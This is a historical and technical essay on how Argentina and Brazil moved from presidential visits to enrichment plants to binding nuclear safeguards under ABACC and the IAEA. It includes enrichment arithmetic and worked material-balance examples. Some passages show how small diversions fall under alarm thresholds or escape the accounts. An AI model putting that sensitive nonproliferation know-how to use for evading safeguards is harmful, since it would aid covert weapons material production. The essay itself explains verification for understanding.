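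At Iperó, the presidents agreed to increase visits and exchanges of information so that each country would know more about the other's programme. They set no number or timetable for the visits, and the promise gave neither government a right to enter a plant that the other wanted to keep closed. They also made the 1985 working group a permanent committee that would meet every 120 days, alternately in Argentina and Brazil, with extra meetings when both sides wanted them. The group already met about every four months, and Ornstein, who sat on both bodies, hardly noticed the change, although he thought the committee had clearer objectives. The committee later met only once a year in each country, and then less often.

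### Both presidents at Ezeiza, November 1988

In October 1988 Brazil adopted a new constitution that bans the use of nuclear energy for non-peaceful ends. The following month Sarney travelled to Argentina to sign an economic integration treaty, and Alfonsín took him to Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina had started to build a pilot reprocessing plant in 1979. Castro Neves recalled that Brazil had long expected Argentina to take up reprocessing, because it suited Argentina's type of reactor. Reprocessing yields plutonium, which can be used in bombs, as highly enriched uranium can, so the visit covered a part of the Argentine programme that the tour of Pilcaniyeu could not have.

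In the declaration they signed at Ezeiza, the presidents set up a joint project on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. A senior scientist at Argentina's atomic energy commission had brought the idea back from India. He proposed to spend ten years on design, mostly on paper, and then build a prototype that both countries would pay for. Ornstein said that Brazil agreed, although it had only a couple of specialists in the subject. Neither government found the money, and small obstacles such as limits on travel ended the project. Ornstein thought that diplomatic cooperation always went much better than cooperation in engineering.

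Brazil did not offer Alfonsín a similar tour of its plutonium work. It had announced in December 1986 that it could produce plutonium on a laboratory scale, and reprocessing was part of the secret programme inherited from its generals. The presidents therefore saw both of Argentina's routes to bomb material but only one of Brazil's.

### How much could Pilcaniyeu have produced?

A knowledgeable visitor to a diffusion plant can learn a good deal by counting the machines. Each stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.0043, the square root of 352/349, where 352 and 349 are the molecular weights of uranium hexafluoride containing the heavier and lighter isotopes. The ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, about 1,260 times higher. Even with perfect membranes, that increase takes nearly 1,700 stages, and a plant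 that draws off product at a useful rate needs about twice as many.

Reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent needs only about a quarter of those stages. A technician in Sarney's party who counted the stages could therefore have told whether Argentina had built the plant to reach weapon grade directly. A low count would not have ruled out weapon-grade production, since an operator can also feed the product of a short chain back through the same machines, though this takes longer.

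Castro Neves, the Brazilian diplomat who studied Pilcaniyeu in 1983, had no chance to count anything there. He concluded from the power supply that Argentina could not enrich uranium at the site on a significant scale. He did not give his figures, but general figures for gaseous diffusion allow a rough test of his conclusion.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose an operator starts with F kilograms of natural uranium and ends up with P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted waste. If the shares of uranium-235 in these are f, p and t, then

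SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

If P is 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb, and the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the operator needs about 5,500 kilograms of natural uranium and about 4,800 SWU. Large diffusion plants used around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the whole job would take about 11.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.3 megawatts continuously for a year.

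The table applies the same arithmetic to other amounts. The usual estimate of Pilcaniyeu's design capacity is 20,000 SWU a year. The last column assumes modern centrifuges that use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

| Output in one year | Separative work (SWU) | Average power by diffusion | Average power by centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg of uranium at 90 per cent | 4,800 | 1.3 MW | 0.03 MW |
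| Pilcaniyeu at full design capacity | 20,000 | 5.5 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Fuel for one large power reactor | about 120,000 | 33 MW | 0.7 MW |

The diplomat was right if "significant" meant industrial. Enriching fuel for even one large power reactor would have taken about 33 megawatts, and probably a good deal more at a small plant with untested compressors. But a bomb needs much less separative work than a year's fuel for such a reactor. Even if Pilcaniyeu used four times as much electricity per SWU as the large plants, Argentina could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year with about 5 megawatts, which an ordinary regional power line can carry. To rule out a slow weapons effort, the diplomat would have had to show that the supply was no more than a megawatt or two and that nobody was about to increase it.

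Ornstein's account supports the diplomat on the facts. He told the Rio meeting that Pilcaniyeu could only have received the large amount of energy needed for diffusion much later, and that his colleagues had trouble building the compressors and making the special oils for them. He was speaking for the side that had built the plant, but he had little reason to understate its achievements so long afterwards. Brazil was probably right to be calm in 1983, but its calm depended on the plant's early technical problems as well as its lack of electricity, and Argentina could fix both.

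At Aramar, enriching enough uranium for one bomb in a year would have taken only about 30 kilowatts. Even if the early Brazilian machines used several times that, their demand would not stand out from that of the lights and pumps at a naval research centre. A visitor could count the centrifuges and estimate their combined capacity, but the navy could reconnect them after the visit to enrich uranium to a higher level.

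### What the tours left out

The visitors could confirm that the plants existed, get an idea of their size and see that the hosts were willing to open them. That willingness mattered at Aramar because the alarms of 1985 had made Argentina doubt that Sarney controlled his armed forces. He was able to bring an Argentine president into the naval plant there, against the advice of his own nuclear commissioner, which suggested that he had some control over the navy. But Argentina learned nothing from the visit about what the air force was doing at Cachimbo.

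The tours could not show how much enriched uranium a country had already made. The unit at Aramar had no past output when Alfonsín saw it, since he helped to start it, but the navy's laboratory in São Paulo had been enriching uranium for about six years by then. Pilcaniyeu had been operating, possibly with interruptions, since at least 1983. Enriched uranium takes up little room. The 25 kilograms in the example above would fill less than two litres as metal, so nobody touring a plant would come across it by accident. A visitor to a chip fab could similarly see the machines but not the chips made the year before.

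To find out, the visitors would have needed the material balance, which compares what goes into a plant with what comes out and what remains inside. An operator who secretly made those 25 kilograms would have used 5,500 kilograms of natural uranium and left nearly as much depleted waste. An accountant with the plant's records, scales and samples of the waste might have noticed that the amounts did not match. The visitors had none of these, and neither government had given the other a list of its nuclear material to check.

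Ornstein's recollections show how little a tour could settle. He went on all the presidential visits and said that they were cordial and that both sides showed everything they had. When the moderator asked what each side had learned about who was ahead, he answered that the plants were too different to compare. His impression at the time was that Argentina was somewhat more advanced, but while listening to the Brazilians in Rio, he said he was now learning that it had been the other way round. He was an experienced nuclear official and not hostile to Brazil, yet he left Aramar with the wrong idea of how far the Brazilians had got.

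Access was generous by the standards of such visits. Ornstein said technicians from both countries could generally go anywhere in the plants they visited. The hosts withheld details of how they made their equipment because these were commercial secrets, but gave their guests a thorough idea of each plant's dimensions and capacity. The guests could have used this to estimate a plant's maximum annual output, but not to tell how much it had actually produced or what the host was doing at sites they did not visit.

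### Visiting and inspecting

Carasales recommended that rivals let each other's political leaders and technical officials "visit (but not inspect)" their nuclear facilities. A visitor comes by invitation, follows a route the host chooses, and has no right to take measurements or return. An inspector enters by right under agreed rules and compares measurements with the host's earlier declaration. The declaration matters as much as the measurements, because an inspector can tell that ten kilograms are missing only by comparing what is there with a declared figure, which a visitor does not have.

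He noted that until 1989 Argentina and Brazil did not use the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding" in any document they signed together, although they often mentioned confidence. This is nearly right, but the Iperó declaration, which does not mention inspection or control, lists "técnicas de salvaguardias" (safeguards techniques) among the fields in which the two countries had made progress. It gives no details and does not apply those techniques to Pilcaniyeu or Aramar. Still, specialists from the two countries were working together on the methods that inspectors use before their governments had agreed to admit any inspectors.

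Carasales wrote that governments always find it hard to accept foreign inspectors, and harder still when all of them come from one former rival. He thought it was too much to ask either Argentina or Brazil to accept inspection by the other alone. The presidents could invite each other without raising this problem, because an invitation gave the visitor no authority to inspect.

He still thought that the visits had worked as confidence-building measures, as had the two governments' habit of telling each other about enrichment before they told anyone else. But he considered that confidence temporary. Each country also had to be sure that the other was not doing anything dangerous out of sight and would not start under a later president. Alfonsín left office in July 1989 and Sarney in March 1990, and neither had given his successor a legal right to enter the other country's plants.

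## How did visits become a binding treaty between 1989 and 1991?

Carlos Menem, a Peronist, succeeded Alfonsín, and Fernando Collor de Mello succeeded Sarney. Both came to power from the opposition. Carasales recalled that many observers wondered whether the nuclear talks would outlast Alfonsín and Sarney, because the two had been so closely identified with them. The worry was reasonable, since a president could end the visits by no longer inviting his counterpart.

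Menem went to Brazil in August 1989, a month after taking office, and told Sarney that he firmly supported nuclear cooperation. Collor visited Menem in July 1990. The two new presidents endorsed the earlier declarations and urged the permanent committee to intensify its work, but neither took on a new obligation.

### What Collor changed in 1990

Collor appointed José Luiz de Santana Carvalho to head Brazil's nuclear energy commission. Rex Nazareth, who headed the commission in 1987, had objected to opening Brazil's plants. The Wilson Center says Carvalho played a very important part in dismantling the parallel programme. Argentina had a direct interest in the dismantling, since Brazil could hardly give a full account of its nuclear material while each agency guarded its own material.

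In September 1990 Collor publicly sealed one of the two shafts at Cachimbo, the air force testing ground. This did little to limit what Brazil could do, since it could drill another shaft. But Collor did get a shaft closed, whereas Sarney said the military had disobeyed his order to close the site. The Wilson Center thinks Collor was addressing people inside Brazil as well as foreign governments.

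Soon afterwards he told the United Nations General Assembly that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions, which it had claimed a right to conduct since 1967. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 1974, in a case about French nuclear tests, that a state's public declaration can be binding if the state intends it to be. But nobody had a right to check whether Brazil was keeping its promise, and Argentina had not yet made the same one.

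### Why other governments were not satisfied

By 1990 Argentina and Brazil had done much to reassure each other but much less to reassure anyone else. Carasales contributed a paper to a seminar in Montevideo in October 1989, attended mainly by Argentine, Brazilian and American experts. He reported that most participants from outside Latin America thought the cooperation served to distract attention from programmes whose ultimate aims were not peaceful. He disagreed, saying the two governments had wanted to protect their own security and build trust in each other, and had never claimed to be doing it for the world.

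That was an honest answer, but it did not deal with the suspicion. Even if two countries trusted each other completely, a third government would still know nothing about enrichment plants that only those two could enter. Carasales conceded that even real inspections by a two-nation body could be superficial, or could hide collusion against a third country. He gave no sign of believing that Argentina and Brazil had colluded, but a foreign government had no way to rule it out.

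The distrust also had practical consequences, since mutual inspection by Argentina and Brazil would not have satisfied the 1978 American export law, which required full-scope safeguards. According to Carasales, policymakers in both countries had concluded by 1990 that outsiders would want a verification system that was part of the global non-proliferation regime. He thought some of the harder steps were easier to take because policymakers knew Washington would welcome them.

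### The declaration of 28 November 1990

Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990, almost five years after Alfonsín and Sarney first met there, and signed a declaration on a common nuclear policy. It contained three commitments, and their order mattered.

The two governments would first set up the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC), which would cover all nuclear activities in both countries. Nuclear Engineering International notes that reciprocal inspections were to begin under this system. The governments would then negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the common system. After signing it, they would take the steps needed to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries, including changes to its text.

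This order gave Argentina and Brazil some control over what they were accepting. They could ask the IAEA to build on their own system, which was easier to defend at home than accepting inspections under the NPT, a treaty both had denounced for over twenty years. They also would not enter Tlatelolco until they had settled how the IAEA would inspect them. The drawback was that if the talks with the IAEA failed, their entry into Tlatelolco would be held up too.

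The common system was similar in scope to the mutual guarantees that Brazil had thought premature in 1985. But the new document was still a presidential declaration that neither congress had ratified, so a later president could have dropped it as easily as the earlier declarations.

The two governments wanted foreigners to notice their declaration. The IAEA's *Argentine-Brazilian Declaration of Common Nuclear Policy* (1990) shows that both countries' missions asked the agency to circulate the text to its member states, and that the presidents' speeches followed on 20 December. Stephen Burns of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent colleagues a copy that the commission's chairman had obtained on a trip to both countries, with a memo headed *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*.

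### The Guadalajara Agreement: what the governments promised

The two governments turned the declaration into a treaty on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico, during the first summit of the Latin American countries with Spain and Portugal. The treaty has 22 articles and a technical annex. The Portuguese text, with a note to the press, is in the Brazilian foreign ministry's review, *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (1991).

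Under Article I, each government must use the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction or control only for peaceful purposes. It may not test, use, make or acquire a nuclear weapon. It also may not receive, store, install or possess one, so it cannot host an ally's weapons. It must prohibit and prevent these weapons activities on its territory. That duty mattered in Brazil because it made the government answerable to Argentina for what its armed services did.

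Article I also bans peaceful nuclear explosives, on the grounds that nobody can at present distinguish them from weapons by technical means. If that became possible, the ban on peaceful devices would lapse and the ban on weapons would remain. This condition probably made the ban easier to accept for officials who had defended the right to peaceful explosions for 24 years.

Article II preserves each country's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to keep its industrial, technological and commercial secrets. Article III preserves the right to use nuclear energy to propel vehicles, including submarines, and classes this as a peaceful use. Argentina had already offered this assurance in 1985.

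Article IV requires both governments to place all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities under the common system, wherever the material is. Before the treaty, the presidents had visited the Pilcaniyeu and Aramar plants as guests, but now each government had to account to the other for the nuclear material in them.

The annex makes an exception for submarine fuel. While a government is using uranium for propulsion, inspections of that uranium, reports on it and access to the accounts all stop. The inspectorate keeps only a record of the total quantity and its composition. Safeguards resume when that use ends. A government could therefore keep uranium away from inspectors for years, and its neighbour would know how much there was but not what had happened to it. The annex extends the exception to other activities that "by their nature" need special treatment, without saying what these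 are.

### The Guadalajara Agreement: ABACC

Article V establishes the common system, and Article VI creates the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. Carasales counts ABACC among the decisions of November 1990, but only the treaty made it a legal person. Under Article VIII it can carry out inspections, choose the inspectors, evaluate their results, and represent the two countries in matters concerning the system. It needs the express permission of both governments to conclude an international agreement.

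ABACC has two organs, a Commission and a Secretariat. The Commission has four members, two from each country. It approves the procedures, supervises the staff, and draws up the list of qualified inspectors from names that the governments propose. The Secretariat does the daily work and sends out inspectors. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternate each year as its secretary. The first had to come from the country that was not hosting the agency, and Article XV put the headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, so the first secretary was to be an Argentine.

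The agency is small. *Coopération nucléaire en Amérique du Sud*, a 1994 account by three of its officials, Marzo, Biaggio and Raffo, lists a secretary, a deputy, six technical staff, two administrators and four assistants. The budget of about two million dollars a year did not cover the pay of some sixty inspectors, about thirty from each country, whom their own governments employed and lent to the agency when needed.

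Article XIII requires Argentine inspectors to check Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to check Argentine ones. Carasales thought neither country would accept inspection by its former rival alone. The treaty avoids this by having the inspectors work for ABACC, and while on duty they answer only to its Secretariat.

This independence is limited because the inspectors go back to jobs with their national authorities. For Argentina and Brazil that was an advantage. An Argentine specialist inspecting a Brazilian plant had good reason to look hard, and his government benefited from his experience when he came home. A third country that suspected the two of colluding would have found the arrangement much less reassuring, because every inspector came from one of them.

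Article XIV made it even harder for outsiders to judge. ABACC may not disclose industrial, commercial or other confidential information about either country's programme without that country's consent, and its staff and inspectors must keep such secrets even after they leave. Each country punishes breaches by its own nationals. These rules let the two countries open their plants to each other without giving away their technology, but a third government could learn the details of ABACC's findings only if the country concerned agreed.

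### What happens if one side cheats

If an inspector's results do not match a country's records, the Secretariat must tell the Commission at once. The Commission then notifies that country, which must correct the problem. If the Commission finds that either country has broken the agreement, it informs both governments.

This procedure has a weakness. According to Marzo and colleagues, the Commission's rules require unanimous decisions, so the two members from the accused country could block a formal finding against it. They could not easily keep the matter secret, though, because the inspectors who found the discrepancy would have come from the other country, which would also have two members on the Commission.

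The other government also does not need the Commission's permission to respond to a serious breach. Article XIX entitles it to end the agreement or suspend all or part of it, and to notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty does not define "serious" or provide a court or arbitrator, and Article XVIII leaves disagreements about the treaty's meaning to diplomats.

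Ending the agreement is a blunt penalty for cheating, because the injured government would lose its right to inspect just when it had reason to be afraid. Cheating would still have had drawbacks, since it would have freed the neighbour from the ban on nuclear weapons and shown the world that the cheating government's programme was not peaceful.

The treaty has no end date, but Article XXII also allows either government to withdraw by diplomatic note with six months' notice, without giving a reason or accusing the other side.

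### The Quadripartite Agreement

Under Article XX, the treaty took effect when the two governments exchanged ratifications, which Marzo and colleagues date to 12 December 1991. The next day, in Vienna, Menem and Collor attended the signing of a safeguards agreement between Argentina, Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC, which had existed in law for one day. The IAEA's board had approved the text on 7 December.

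The negotiators finished less than five months after Guadalajara, although the task was awkward. The agreement had four parties, and two of them, Argentina and Brazil, had long opposed IAEA inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Another difficulty, according to Carasales, was an unspoken understanding that the obligations would be virtually the same as those of the NPT. The Brazilian government says it was the first time the two countries had negotiated with an international body as one delegation.

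Brazil's foreign ministry told the press in July 1991 that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had called the planned agreement *sui generis*, or one of a kind. The negotiators had looked at other models, especially the IAEA's arrangement with the non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. Euratom already had its own inspectors, so in that respect ABACC was less novel than the ministry's remark implied.

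In the *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991, text from the Centre for International Law), both countries accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, the full-scope coverage that the Carter administration had demanded in 1977. Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that these safeguards are applied. The IAEA checks the findings of the common system and must make its own measurements and observations, so it does not have to rely on ABACC's findings alone. The parties also agree to avoid duplicating each other's work.

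Several clauses protect the countries being inspected. A government can ask IAEA staff to study its most sensitive design information on its own premises or ABACC's, so that no copy leaves the country. It can also object, through ABACC, to an individual inspector. If repeated refusals would hold up inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's board.

For submarine fuel, Article 13 is somewhat stricter than the Guadalajara annex. The government must tell the IAEA what it plans, confirm that it will not use the material for weapons while it is outside normal safeguards, and agree with the IAEA on when those safeguards will resume. Exempting any other activity from normal safeguards requires the IAEA's agreement, whereas the annex mentions only activities that need special treatment. But the IAEA has no power to approve the submarine project and no access to classified information about it. The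 IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for NPT members has a similar exception.

The largest change was in how breaches are handled. Under Article 15, the IAEA's board can act whenever inspectors cannot confirm that all the safeguarded material has stayed out of nuclear explosives. A country that blocks inspectors or loses track of its uranium can therefore be reported to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly without proof of diversion. The board can also take other measures under the IAEA's statute. The accused country's members could block a finding in ABACC's Commission, but they cannot veto the board's finding. Most other disputes can go to five arbitrators, whose decision is binding.

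Under Article 26, however, the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only while Argentina and Brazil remain parties to the bilateral Guadalajara Agreement. So in 1991 either government could have ended full-scope IAEA safeguards in both countries by giving the other six months' notice that it was leaving the Guadalajara Agreement. The older safeguards at particular plants, which the new agreement suspended where it could, would then have applied again.

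The agreement did not enter into force until 4 March 1994, more than two years after the signing. Carasales wrote that Brazil took much longer than Argentina to approve it because an active Brazilian lobby opposed both this agreement and Tlatelolco. ABACC had already begun work by then. It received the first inventories from both countries in September 1992 and started with the material that no IAEA agreement covered. By December 1993 it had verified the initial inventories of that material, and inspectors had carried out 56 inspections in the two countries. Each country's inspectors were therefore measuring material from the other's secret programme before the IAEA had the right to do so.

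### Joining Tlatelolco and the NPT

Argentina and Brazil wanted changes to the Treaty of Tlatelolco's control procedures before they would enter it. Brazil's foreign ministry complained that some clauses could lead to "excessive and unnecessary" requests for inspection. Chile joined them in proposing amendments, and Mexico, which held the treaty's official documents, consulted the other members. A conference in Mexico City approved the amendments unanimously on 26 August 1992. The amendments left special inspections to the IAEA instead of the regional agency.

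Argentina ratified the treaty and its amendments on 18 January 1994. Brazil ratified the amendments on 30 May and gave up the condition that had kept the treaty from applying to it since the 1960s. Cuba, the main state that had not yet joined, did not sign until March 1995.

Brazil's foreign ministry had presented the 1991 agreements as a full and sufficient guarantee that both countries' nuclear programmes were peaceful, which implied that joining the NPT was unnecessary. Carasales, writing in 1995, considered the obligations both countries had already accepted greater than those of the NPT. Given these obligations, Brazil saw no reason to join the treaty as well, but Argentina had no objection to doing so.

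Argentina's Congress approved the NPT on 23 December 1994, with only token resistance from Alfonsín's Radical Party. The government deposited its accession in Washington on 10 February 1995. Carasales predicted that Brazil would join in the long run, and according to ABACC it did so in 1998.

Joining Tlatelolco and the NPT changed little about who inspected what, because the Quadripartite Agreement already provided safeguards on all nuclear material. But it removed two weak points in the 1991 arrangements. First, the NPT bans all nuclear explosive devices for its non-nuclear members, whether or not anyone can tell a peaceful device from a weapon. Second, both treaties require a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. If one government left the Guadalajara Agreement and this ended the Quadripartite Agreement, both countries would still have to accept IAEA safeguards unless they also withdrew from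 Tlatelolco and the NPT.

### The steps from 1980 to 1998

| Date and step | What the governments promised | What someone could check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1980: cooperation agreement | Exchanges of experts and joint research | Nothing about enrichment | Nobody |
| 30 November 1985: Foz do Iguaçu declaration | Peaceful purposes only; a joint working group | Nothing; each side could ask questions | Nobody |
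| 29 July 1986: Protocol 11 | Prompt notice of nuclear accidents and mutual help | Nothing about enrichment | Nobody |
| 10 December 1986: Protocol 17 and Brasília declaration | Joint work in named technical fields; nuclear cooperation as a way to build confidence | Nothing about enrichment | Nobody |
| 17 July 1987: visit to Pilcaniyeu and Viedma declaration | Less secrecy | The plant's existence, layout and size that day | Sarney and his party, by invitation |
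| September 1987: Ricupero's mission | Nothing new; Brazil gave advance notice that it could enrich uranium | Nothing | Nobody |
| 8 April 1988: visit to Aramar and Iperó declaration | More visits; a permanent committee | The plant's existence, layout and size that day | Alfonsín and his party, by invitation |
| October 1988: Brazil's constitution | No use of nuclear energy in Brazil for non-peaceful ends | Nothing from abroad | Brazil's own institutions |
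| 29 November 1988: visit to Ezeiza and declaration | Further dialogue; a joint breeder reactor project | The unfinished reprocessing plant as it stood that day | Sarney and his party, by invitation |
| 6 July 1990: Buenos Aires communiqué | Support for the earlier declarations | Nothing | Nobody |
| September 1990: Collor's shaft and UN speech | No peaceful nuclear explosions by Brazil | That Brazil had sealed one shaft | Anyone whom Brazil showed the site |
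| 28 November 1990: declaration on a common nuclear policy | A common accounting system, an IAEA agreement and entry into Tlatelolco | Some nuclear material and records, through first reciprocal inspections | Specialists from the other country, with no treaty right yet |
| 18 July 1991: Guadalajara Agreement, in force 12 December 1991 | Peaceful use only; no nuclear explosives of any kind; all nuclear material under the common system | All declared nuclear material except submarine fuel in use | ABACC, with inspectors from the other country |
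| 13 December 1991: Quadripartite Agreement, in force 4 March 1994 | Full-scope IAEA safeguards | The same material, with the IAEA's own measurements | The IAEA and ABACC |
| 18 January 1994 (Argentina) and 30 May 1994 (Brazil): Tlatelolco | No nuclear weapons, as a pledge to the whole region | The same material, with special inspections if needed | The IAEA and ABACC |
| 10 February 1995 (Argentina) and 1998 (Brazil): NPT | No nuclear explosives, as a pledge to all members | The same material | The IAEA and ABACC |

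## How does the common accounting system check a country's declaration?

When the presidents toured the enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, neither had a list of the other country's nuclear material to compare with what he saw. Argentina and Brazil first exchanged lists of their nuclear material and plants in January 1991, six months before they signed the treaty that created ABACC. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who worked for the agency, explained how this came about in a 1996 talk, published in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*.

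In July 1990 the two governments asked their technicians to write common accounting rules. Marzo found the request mysterious. Nobody had mentioned the IAEA or a new agency, and the technicians assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other's plants. They based their draft on the IAEA's older rules for safeguards at individual plants. When they learned that the IAEA would be involved, they had to rewrite it to fit the agency's rules for whole countries, and plant operators had to change how they kept records.

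### What each country declares

The accounts start with the records of a plant's operator, who reports to a national regulator. The regulator reports to ABACC, and ABACC reports to the IAEA. Marzo contrasted this with Euratom, whose inspectors deal directly with operators. He thought the extra level made the South American system complicated, but said the system worked.

Each government declares the design of its plants as well as the material in them. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the design declaration gives a plant's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator measures that material. The government must submit the declaration before any nuclear material enters a new plant, and must report relevant changes in advance. Inspectors compare the building with the declaration. ABACC's inspectors look for changes on every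 inspection, because an extra pipe or an unexplained room could be the first sign that someone plans to divert material.

Full accounting begins when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Uranium mills produce a less pure concentrate, which the agreement requires governments to report only when they import or export it. This matters in Brazil, which has its own uranium mines.

General rules apply to every plant. ABACC also negotiates an application manual for each plant with the government concerned (ABACC, 2004). Unlike the IAEA's equivalent documents, the manual includes the duties of the operator and the national regulator.

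### Dividing a plant into areas

ABACC and the IAEA use the design declaration to divide plants into material balance areas, where everything that enters or leaves can be measured, as can everything inside when necessary. An area might be a whole laboratory or one workshop in a fuel factory. Smaller areas make it easier to find where a loss happened, but they need more measurements.

The operator records the weight of each batch of material that crosses the boundary and, for enriched uranium, its uranium-235 content. Reports on these movements are due within thirty days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, measuring everything present, and has thirty days to report the result. ABACC processed 579 accounting reports from the two countries in 2024 and audited the books at nuclear plants 95 times, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

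### Counting, weighing, sampling and sealing

An inspection begins in Rio de Janeiro, where the inspectors learn about the plant and collect their instruments and seals. The operator accompanies them on site. The inspectors compare the plant's books with the reports ABACC has received, then check whether the material listed in them is there.

At a reactor, inspectors can mostly count, because fuel assemblies are separate objects. They must weigh and sample powder, liquid and gas, and they choose some containers at random instead of testing them all. A portable detector can estimate uranium's enrichment from its radiation without anyone opening the container. For a more exact result, inspectors send a small sample to a laboratory. In 2024 they took 1,581 readings with portable instruments and 49 samples of nuclear material. According to Marzo and colleagues, ABACC's policy in its early years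 was to have Argentine samples analysed in Brazil and Brazilian samples analysed in Argentina.

Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, so they do not need to measure it again at every inspection. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024. It also owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. At some power stations, the equipment sends a signal to Rio showing whether it is working, so technicians can repair a fault before inspectors lose track of the material.

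Inspectors also collect dust, and took 56 of these environmental samples in 2024. Enrichment plants release minute amounts of uranium, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. If a plant declared that it enriched uranium to 4 per cent and inspectors found particles at 60 per cent, the operator would have to explain them even if the rest of the uranium had left the site.

Some inspections are unannounced, including 17 in 2024, of which 15 were in Brazil. Marzo said in 1996 that surprise visits to the navy's centrifuge plant caused practical difficulties because it stood on a military base with its own chain of command and other secret installations. ABACC still inspected the plant, since the treaty covers both military and civilian nuclear work.

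### Inspectors from the other country

As the 1991 treaty requires, Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, and they answer only to ABACC's Secretariat while on duty. The Secretariat chooses them for each mission from an approved list, which had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines at the end of 2024. It called on 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines that year.

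The Secretariat tries to send two people, a safeguards specialist and an expert in designing or running that type of plant. The specialist concentrates on the records and measurements, while the plant expert is better at noticing altered equipment. Marzo and colleagues observed that plant experts who had inspected in the other country returned with a better understanding of what inspectors need, and could improve the records and measurements at their own plants.

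Part-time inspectors also have drawbacks. The next team may be made up of different people, so each report has to be detailed enough for them to continue the work. ABACC's inspectors worked about 1,200 days for the agency in 2024 and spent 543 of them in plants. An expert who runs a plant may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues across the border who could later inspect it. Joint inspections with the IAEA reduce that risk, because the IAEA's staff don't have this reason to be lenient.

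### The material balance

At the end of a period, inspectors compare the amount of material that should be in an area with the amount that is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

In an invented example, a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 1,000 kilograms and ships 980. It should have 420 kilograms left, but the year-end inventory comes to 415.

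400 + 1,000 − 980 − 415 = 5 kg

Five kilograms seem to be missing, but scales and laboratory analyses have errors. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve and together give the result a standard deviation of 3 kilograms. Even if nobody has taken anything, a gap of 5 kilograms or more will appear about once in 21 balances. An agency that raised an alarm each time would have three or four false alarms a year from 75 such factories. If it sets the alarm at three standard deviations, which is 9 kilograms here, an honest factory will trigger it only about once in 740 balances, and the 5-kilogram gap will not raise an alarm.

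The seriousness of a gap also depends on the material. The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. A gap of five kilograms contains only 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, but 4.5 kilograms, almost a fifth of a significant quantity, if it is weapon-grade. Inspectors would therefore want much better measurements of weapon-grade uranium.

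A high threshold also makes theft harder to detect. Someone who took 9 kilograms from this factory would have an even chance of being detected, and the chance reaches 95 per cent only at about 14 kilograms. At a factory that handled a hundred times as much uranium with the same relative accuracy, the threshold would be 900 kilograms, which at 4 per cent enrichment is about half a significant quantity. Inspectors of large plants therefore rely on seals and cameras as well as on the accounts.

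If the same factory shows a gap of 5 kilograms every year, the total soon becomes larger than chance can easily explain. The table assumes each year's errors are independent. This is a simplification, because one year's closing inventory is the next year's opening inventory.

| Years | Total missing | Standard deviation of the total | Missing amount in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 kg | 3.0 kg | 1.7 |
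| 2 | 10 kg | 4.2 kg | 2.4 |
| 3 | 15 kg | 5.2 kg | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20 kg | 6.0 kg | 3.3 |

In the fourth year the total passes the alarm threshold, although no single year came close to it. This would not prove theft, because a scale that weighed every shipment half a per cent too low would make 4.9 kilograms a year appear to be missing, and uranium can also build up in pipes and filters. Inspectors can test the scale with standard weights and compare its readings with the customer's. If the customer recorded 985 kilograms, that would suggest the factory's scale was wrong. Inspectors can also ask the operator to clean out the equipment. If none of this accounted for the missing uranium, diversion would become a serious possibility.

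### Checking centrifuges behind panels at Resende

The owner of an enrichment plant has good reason to hide its machines, because a competitor or a country seeking nuclear weapons could copy them. The Quadripartite Agreement lets a government ask for a special balance area around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing the step itself.

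As another example, suppose an operator feeds 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, into an enrichment plant. The plant turns this into 111 kilograms enriched to 4 per cent and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent. If the operator secretly makes 1 kilogram at 90 per cent and removes it, the total weight falls by only a thousandth, which weighing might not detect. But the remaining uranium contains only 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235, about an eighth less than it should, and sampling the product and waste would reveal the shortfall.

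This method fails if the operator brings in uranium that is not in the accounts and takes all of it out again. The books would still balance because they would record neither movement. To rule this out, inspectors need some access to the centrifuge hall to look for extra pipes or connections.

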